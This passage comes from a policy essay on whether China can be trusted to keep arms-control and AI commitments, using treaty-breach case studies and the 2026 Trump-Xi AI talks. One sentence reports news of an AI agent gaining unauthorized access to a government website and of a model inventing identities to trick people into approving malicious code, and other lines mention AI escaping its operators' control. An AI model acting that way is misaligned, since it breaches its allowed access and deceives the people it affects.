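This evidence is inconclusive. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said its stations had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. The events were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can detect explosions, so it could not identify their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reports that an American think tank's review of satellite images was also inconclusive.

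Decoupling would make a test much harder to identify. In rock like that at Lop Nur, China's former test site, it might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Stations near a known test site can sometimes detect explosions that small, but telling them apart from minor earthquakes is difficult.

China's government called the accusation completely groundless and said that the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests, a step President Trump had announced in October 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's interview *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) quotes the monitoring organization as having found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But six days later, the organization's head said only that it could not tell from its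 data what had caused the events.

The American case also has a weakness, because Washington's annual compliance reports, including the one from April 2025, never listed the alleged test, as The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* points out. Officials may have been protecting secret intelligence, or they may have had doubts.

People who start with different beliefs will still be far apart after seeing evidence like this. Suppose the seismic signal is three times as likely if China tested as if it did not. An analyst who had thought a test was 30 percent likely should raise that to 56 percent, while one who had thought it was 5 percent likely should raise that to only 14 percent. Such evidence also hurts China if it is innocent, because it has no good way to prove that it did not test.

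The dispute continued in August 2026, when Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, argued that the suspected tests justified preparing to resume American testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). The two governments have also held quiet talks about China's arsenal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

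On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. Such visits could build trust, but they would reveal little about what happened underground in 2020. The CTBT allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which both countries have helped delay.

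### Comparing the five promises

| Promise | Gain from a breach | Who at home could object | Who could detect a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972: no biological weapons | A weapon that rivals had given up | Politburo members, but none is known to have done so | Spies and defectors | A massive secret breach |
| Soviet Union, 1987: no medium-range missiles | Fairly small | Generals, who disliked the promise itself | Inspectors and satellites | It destroyed its declared missiles; Russia later broke the treaty |
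| China, 2015: no hacking for trade secrets | Costly technology for very little | Nobody with an obvious reason | Hacked companies and security firms | Break-ins fell, mostly for other reasons; the US and Britain later alleged breaches |
| China, 2015: no intention to militarize the Spratlys | Military control of a disputed sea | Nobody with an obvious reason | Anyone with satellite images | China armed the islands and calls the weapons defensive |
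| China, 1996: no nuclear tests | Better warhead designs | Diplomats, but they have little power over the army | Seismic stations, except for very small tests | No large test; the US alleges a small one in 2020 |

The party's institutions correlate poorly with whether it kept its promises. The worst breach took place under Brezhnev, when senior officials could act against the leader but did not want to on this issue. This supports the earlier argument that powerful colleagues help only if they want the promise kept.

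Inspection fits the two Soviet cases better. Under Gorbachev, the party kept the missile treaty while American inspectors were counting his missiles. In the same years, it broke its uninspected promise on biological weapons by continuing a programme he had been in charge of since 1985. Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty, so he might have kept it without inspectors, but a change of leader or party can't explain why the party broke the other promise.

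Even this comparison has problems, because Gorbachev negotiated the missile treaty himself but inherited the biological programme, and admitting to it could have wrecked his other agreements. Historians also disagree about how much he knew and whether he could have made the generals stop. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a memo about the programme that a Politburo colleague sent Gorbachev in May 1990, so he had been told by then at the latest.

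Gorbachev made another uninspected promise in 1991, when he and President George H. W. Bush each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Yeltsin renewed the Soviet promise in 1992. DiNanno says that Russia disregarded it and later expanded these forces. But most outside estimates put Russia's stock today far below the Soviet level of 1991, so Moscow seems to have carried out a large part of the cuts without inspections. It had its own reasons to make them, because it was short of money and worried about losing track of the warheads. A government can therefore keep a promise for some time without inspections if doing so suits it.

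The Spratly case shows that detection is not enough. Foreign governments could see the missiles, but they had no agreed definition of militarization and were unwilling to impose a heavy penalty. In the hacking case they could see less, but the United States had threatened a penalty that China took seriously, and the number of break-ins fell.

### What five cases cannot prove

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong or the stakes were high, so they are not a random sample. Minor promises that are quietly kept attract little attention, and leaving them out makes party-states look less reliable than they are. The sample also omits cheating that nobody discovered, which has the opposite effect, and we can't say which bias is larger.

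There are also very few cases. If inspections made no difference and the Soviet Union had a 50% chance of keeping each treaty, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it broke the uninspected treaty and kept the inspected one. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the value of the weapon, the leader and the state of relations with the United States.

A stronger test would start with a complete list of the arms promises that party-states and democracies have made. For each promise, researchers would record how strict the inspections were and how much the government was likely to gain by cheating, before checking whether it kept its word. They would then compare promises that were alike in both respects. Even then, they would know less about the promises of the most secretive governments.

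### A democratic breach

Democracies have broken similar promises. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The agreement gave Canada no right to inspect the reactor. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

India had an elected parliament, opposition parties and a lively press, but they had no chance to object to the nuclear test because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had decided on it with a handful of scientists and advisers. Most of her ministers learned of it at the last moment or afterwards. Canada had warned her in 1971 that such a test would make it reconsider its help, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test, but her popularity in India rose.

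This case closely resembles the Chinese and Soviet ones. The Indian government could use a vague word to claim that it had kept its promise, as China did in the Spratlys, and no inspectors were there to check, as with the Soviet biological weapons. Indian voters also behaved much as Chinese nationalists might if their government broke a limit on AI and gained a powerful new technology.

The United States has tended to abandon its promises more openly. In the Iran nuclear deal, it promised not to reimpose certain sanctions while Iran kept to limits on its nuclear work. Both presidents called for full implementation of the deal at the 2015 news conference. In May 2018 President Trump announced that he would reimpose the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits.

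Washington has also left agreements through their exit clauses, which is not a breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. An open exit lets the other side respond sooner than a secret breach does. Iran knew at once that the United States had abandoned its promise, and it began to exceed the deal's uranium limits the following year. The United States and Britain needed about 15 years to get a detailed account of what Biopreparat was doing.

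## What China has promised about AI, and how strong each promise is

China has signed no treaty that limits AI, and none of its pledges caps how powerful an AI system may be. It has made its promises mostly in joint announcements with the United States and in proposals to the whole world. Some are so general that nobody could prove China had broken them.

### What China has undertaken

| Date | What China undertook | Form | What would clearly break it |
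|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's published account of a presidential meeting | Letting a machine decide on a launch |
| July 2025 | Called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | Action plan addressed to all countries | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Agreed to hold an AI dialogue with the United States and open a channel for AI incidents | Parallel announcements | Refusing to meet or to open the channel |
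| November 2026 | Agreed, according to an American minister, that no major military operation should start without a human | The minister's account in a television interview | Unclear |

Xi and President Joe Biden made the nuclear statement in Peru, two months before Biden left office. It is the only written pledge in the table that rules out a particular act. Neither president signed anything, but both governments published the commitment, so neither government can plausibly deny making it. The pledge is narrow, since each country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise its leader. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse broader principles on military AI that about 60 countries supported.

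China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is better read as a proposal than as a promise. China published it at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes both the plan and Li's call. This collection of statements was compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The plan renewed a 2023 initiative in which China supported United Nations talks on an international body to govern AI. Both documents describe what all countries should do, and neither sets a limit or deadline for China.

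The September 2026 agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The two countries agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. The texts differ on whether the next exchange will take place "by" November (the White House) or "in" November (China's State Council). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to adopt. However, *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, keeps "artificial intelligence".

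A more serious gap is that the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, and Hürriyet Daily News reports in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that the two sides had also discussed early warnings. But the published sentences don't require either country to warn the other. China, like the United States, could therefore keep the agreement by opening the channel and never using it.

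*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports analysts' view that the summit's working groups could still help stop disputes from escalating. But such arrangements can lapse without anyone breaking a promise. An earlier AI dialogue between the two governments met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In public, however, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*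 (2026).

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

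But the evidence for this agreement is Bessent's account in a television interview. According to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how it would work. In his general calls for human control, which are consistent with Bessent's account, Xi doesn't mention military operations or say who would have to approve them.

The American and Chinese accounts had already differed after the leaders met in Beijing in May. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the Chinese statements affirmed neither point. American officials may have mistaken polite agreement for a commitment, or China may have agreed in private to things it did not want to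 publish. Either way, China could easily deny later that it had made the Shenzhen promise.

Any written version would have to define "major", because Bessent's word leaves as much room for argument as "militarization" did in Xi's 2015 statement on the Spratly Islands. A Chinese commander could treat a drone swarm's attack on one ship as minor, while the ship's owner would consider it major.

### What Chinese companies have promised

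In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them and no level of danger at which a company must stop.

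The AI company Zhipu had made a stricter promise that May at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. They were also supposed to publish those thresholds by February 2025. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories.

American executives have since gone further, at least in public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had cut back its development work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, so a similar announcement from DeepSeek or Alibaba could make it easier for American companies to hold back. It would be weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, because the government could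 train a forbidden system in its own laboratories or order a company to do so.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, created in 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is mainly a network of existing universities and laboratories that does research and represents China abroad. It is not a regulator, so it cannot order anyone to stop a training run.

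The association's leaders include three prominent academics, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao. MIRI notes that all three have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, and Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. These scholars can explain the danger in terms Chinese officials trust, and they would be well placed to examine an incident with foreign scientists. But they can only try to persuade the government. If Xi decided to break a limit on AI, the association would have no more power to stop him than the Chinese diplomats who would have to defend the decision.

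### Promising signals or good diplomacy?

MIRI argues that China's statements show that it wants to coordinate on AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who once worked under Xi, warned in Davos against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

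Seven of the collection's eleven entries concern official statements or documents, and the other four concern scholars and the safety association. Only the nuclear statement commits China to refrain from something specific. The most informative entry may be a party document from July 2024, because Chinese officials read party documents as instructions, while a speech in Davos is meant for foreigners. The document listed AI among dangers such as biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring AI safety.

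Other observers see these promises mainly as diplomacy. They think China gains influence by asking for rules under the United Nations, where it has many supporters, especially while the American government rejects global governance of AI. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). At the September summit, Xi could sound responsible without agreeing to give anything up by saying he wanted to ensure AI was "always under human control".

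China's domestic policy prioritizes growth. In August 2025 the cabinet set targets for the use of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. When Amodei proposed slowing frontier development, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called it fearmongering, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump called the same fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both governments softened their tone before the summit, but their first reactions suggest that neither wanted to limit AI capabilities.

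Most analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation was unlikely in the near future. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan University (2026) is more hopeful about the long term.

The two readings can both be right, because a government may fear losing control of AI and also enjoy lecturing its rival about it. Speeches can't show how much each motive matters. Suppose a government that would keep a limit has a 95 percent chance of making such speeches, and one that would break it has an 80 percent chance. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that China would keep the limit should be only 54 percent confident after hearing them. If the chances of accepting foreign monitors at a large data centre were 40 percent and 5 percent, seeing China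 accept them would raise that confidence from 50 to 89 percent.

### A treaty plan that assumes independent regulators

Some proposed treaties ask China for promises that its political system is badly suited to keep. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the British campaign group ControlAI, would forbid the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their operators' control, and require licences for large models. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" could stop training runs and close companies.

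Critics object that China has no regulators independent of the party and is unlikely to create any. Ministries answer to the party, so a regulator who found a violation at a politically important laboratory would need permission to act. The regulator might overlook a small breach, then find it harder to report the next one.

Local officials are another weak point, because they want the jobs, investment and prestige that an AI company brings. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected factories by under-reporting pollution and disabling air monitors. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in Anhui, where the AI company iFlytek is based, would have similar reasons to warn a local laboratory about an inspection.

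A company might also train several models just under the legal limit, on chips from different sources, and combine them later. Internal review boards might not stop this. Nobody inside the shopping company Pinduoduo stopped it from releasing apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data.

These are good reasons to replace independent regulators with competent ones whose work foreigners can check. Central inspection teams could bypass local officials, and party committees inside companies could help if the leadership wanted the rules enforced. China's civil nuclear industry works somewhat like this, since Chinese agencies supervise it and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some sites.

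China's nuclear safeguards agreement is a limited precedent for AI. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA may inspect only those. An AI agreement on the same terms would not cover the military's computers. More party control would help keep companies and provinces in line with an agreement, but it would not prevent a breach that the leadership ordered.

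The critics' most important point is that China will be harder to punish for breaking an agreement once it can make enough of its own advanced chips. It still depends on foreign technology for its best chips, so for now it has more to lose. A treaty that leaves the danger of countries breaking it to a later phase would put off the problem until China was harder to punish. The same critics add that the United States may be the bigger obstacle to an agreement today.

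### Comparing three possible promises

Suppose China and the United States made the same three promises: to keep a human in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, to report serious AI incidents to each other within three days, and not to train any AI system using more than a stated amount of computing. The table gives rough judgements of how strong each promise would be without inspectors.

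| Promise | Country | Gain from breaking it | Penalty at home | Penalty abroad | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in nuclear decisions | China | Small | Very small | Large | Very low |
| | United States | Small | Moderate | Large | Low |
| Reporting incidents | China | Moderate | Very small | Small | Fairly low |
| | United States | Moderate | Moderate | Small | High for companies, low for the military |
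| Computing limit | China | Large and growing | Very small, possibly negative | Large now, but shrinking | Low |
| | United States | Large already | Small to moderate | Moderate | Fairly high for companies, low for the military |

China's and the United States' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are about equally strong, because neither leader has much reason to break them. After purging most of his top generals, Xi is unlikely to hand the launch decision to software that other people wrote. An American president has a similar interest in keeping that decision, and Congress declared in a 2024 law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action.

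A leader could be more tempted to automate the launch decision if he feared that a sudden attack would kill him before he could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation after such an attack, but its designers still left the last step to officers in a bunker. The more likely danger is that a human remains formally in charge but has only a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice. Neither country could detect this in the other, and the 2024 wording does not forbid it.

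The broader understanding that Bessent described would be weaker. Drones that choose their own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, so both armies would gain a lot from removing the human. An investigator examining the wreckage might not be able to tell whether anyone had approved the attack.

The promise to report incidents is where the two countries differ most. An American company would find it hard to hide a serious accident for long. ChinaTechNews recounts 2026 news reports that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website and that an Anthropic model had invented identities to trick real people into approving malicious code. A classified American project could hide much more, but the American government has less control than China's over what the public learns about the rest of the industry.

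In China, the officials nearest to an accident often have the most reason to conceal it. International health rules require China to report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them, but the World Health Organization first learned of the Covid-19 outbreak from a notice on a Wuhan government website and had to ask Beijing for details. In early January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. This suggests that China might fail to report an AI incident even if Xi wanted it reported.

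A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, refused a call from his American counterpart.

A promise to report incidents is useful because a government has to keep it repeatedly. Suppose a country hides five incidents in a year and each has a separate 20 percent chance of coming to light. The other side then has a 67 percent chance of discovering at least one. A single secret training run with the same odds would probably stay secret. Reports would therefore let both governments learn early, and without giving up much, how the other behaves.

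The computing limit is the weakest of the three promises for both countries. American companies have more advanced chips, so the United States could gain more by cheating soon after signing. Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. Until it catches up, a shortage of chips would help to hold China to the agreement. As its supply improves, China will have more to gain from breaking the agreement and less to fear from American export controls. China can also punish the United States, because American industry depends heavily on Chinese rare earths. Many other countries, however, would hesitate to confront either power.

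A computing limit without inspectors would have the same main weakness in both countries. Either government could probably hide a forbidden training run at a military site, and either leader could claim that the other had cheated first. The differences between the two countries matter less. The American government would run a somewhat greater risk of exposure by a legislator, journalist or engineer, but an American promise made by executive agreement might not survive the next election, while Xi could keep a Chinese one in force for many years if he still wanted it.

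### How advanced AI could change the comparison

If AI systems began to do most of the work of improving AI, the US or China could suddenly gain so much from breaking a computing limit that the anger of American voters or Chinese officials would do little to deter it.

Advanced AI could also free a ruler from relying on people to carry out his orders. An army that relied on autonomous weapons would contain fewer people who could refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, but the party replaced and jailed him, and other units obeyed. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, however, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

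The earlier example, based on Boix and Svolik's model, assumed that a government needs people who hold 60 percent of the power. A ruler who controlled 35 percent himself could still fall. If automated police and weapons raised his share above 40 percent, no revolt could succeed even if every ally deserted him, though his colleagues might still meet, vote and know which promises he had broken.

China is closer to that point than the United States because Xi already controls appointments and the security services. But American constraints also depend on people, because courts need officials to obey their rulings and newspapers need sources inside the government. A president who could run the army and the administration with AI systems that obeyed only him would be much harder to hold to a promise. That could shrink the democratic advantage by weakening the American promise.

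AI could also make promises easier to keep. An AI inspector might examine a military data centre, report only whether it found a forbidden training run, and erase everything else it learned. That would ease the conflict between inspection and military secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and neither would accept one that the other had built alone.

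China's promises would also be more credible if its leaders feared AI themselves. The party has always tried to prevent any organization it doesn't control from becoming powerful. If its leaders came to believe that a superintelligent system might escape their control, they would see much less to gain from building one in secret. Xi's repeated phrase about human control may reflect such a fear, but the evidence would be stronger if China had cancelled a promising project because of it.

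### Steps that would cost China something if it reneged

A government can make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it breaks its word, which Fearon calls tying its hands. China could begin by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in matching Chinese and English texts, with a definition of "major military action". The Chinese and U.S. governments have agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. China would give up little by publishing the understanding, but it could no longer deny having promised anything.

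China could also report an embarrassing incident at one of its state laboratories before anyone else knew. If it let the safety association's scientists investigate with foreign colleagues and publish their findings, it could not easily end the arrangement without silencing some of its best-known researchers. One of them, Yao, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and foreign scientists would notice if he stopped answering their messages.

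It would be a bigger sacrifice for China to stay dependent on foreign chips under licences that would lapse if it expelled inspectors. But China is trying to become less dependent. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China is allowed to buy, as Chinese companies try to develop their own. They have good commercial reasons to do so, since Washington has repeatedly tightened its export rules. An American offer would therefore have to guarantee supplies for as long as China kept the agreement.

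The strongest arrangement would make punishment nearly automatic. China could place a large share of its advanced chips in a neutral country, where Chinese companies would use them under joint monitoring. The host would cut off access if inspectors found a forbidden run or if China expelled them from its domestic data centres. Suppose the chips were worth $60 billion to China and a breach would gain it $40 billion. The threat of losing access to the chips would deter a breach if the chance of detection were at least 67 percent. Enforcement would not depend on a foreign leader's willingness to impose sanctions, although the host would have to withstand pressure from Beijing.

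China would have good reason to demand a matching deposit from the United States, whose companies own more of the chips. Even then, both governments would have to hand over the chips before either could build the forbidden system, because a country close to a decisive military lead might give up $60 billion for that lead.
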